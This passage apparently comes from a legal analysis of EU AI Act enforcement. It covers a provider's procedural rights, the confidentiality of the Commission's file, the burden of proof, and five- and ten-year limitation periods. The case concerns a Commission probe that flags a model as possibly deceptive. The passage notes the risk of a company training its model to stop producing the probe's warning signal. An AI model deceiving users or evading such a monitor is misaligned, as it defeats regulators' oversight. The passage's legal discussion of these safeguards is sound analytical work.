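The company has a right to reply before the Commission fines it. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94 Procedural Rights of Economic Operators of the General-Purpose AI Model* shows that model providers also have the procedural rights in the EU's older law on market surveillance, including the right to receive reasons for a decision. Under the 2026 regulation, the company's outside experts may not pass on what they see in the Commission's file. They could therefore test the Commission's probe and labelled examples without showing the company how to train its model to stop producing the warning signal.

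Neither the AI Act nor the regulation sets a numerical standard of proof. In EU competition cases, the Commission bears the burden of proof and the company gets the benefit of the doubt. Courts would probably take the same approach here, so a score would not be enough if a broken probe could explain it equally well.

The Commission could more easily fine the company for refusing access to the model or giving misleading answers, because it would not have to prove that the model deceived anyone. A disputed reading too weak to support a finding of deception could still lead to a fine on one of these grounds.

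The long period allowed for imposing a fine is a further difficulty. The Commission has five years, counted from the end of the infringement if it was continuing. A request for information restarts the period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. By then the company may have replaced the model many times. Nobody will be able to repeat the reading in court unless the company keeps the weights from before and after the March update, the matching versions of the probe, and the flagged conversations.
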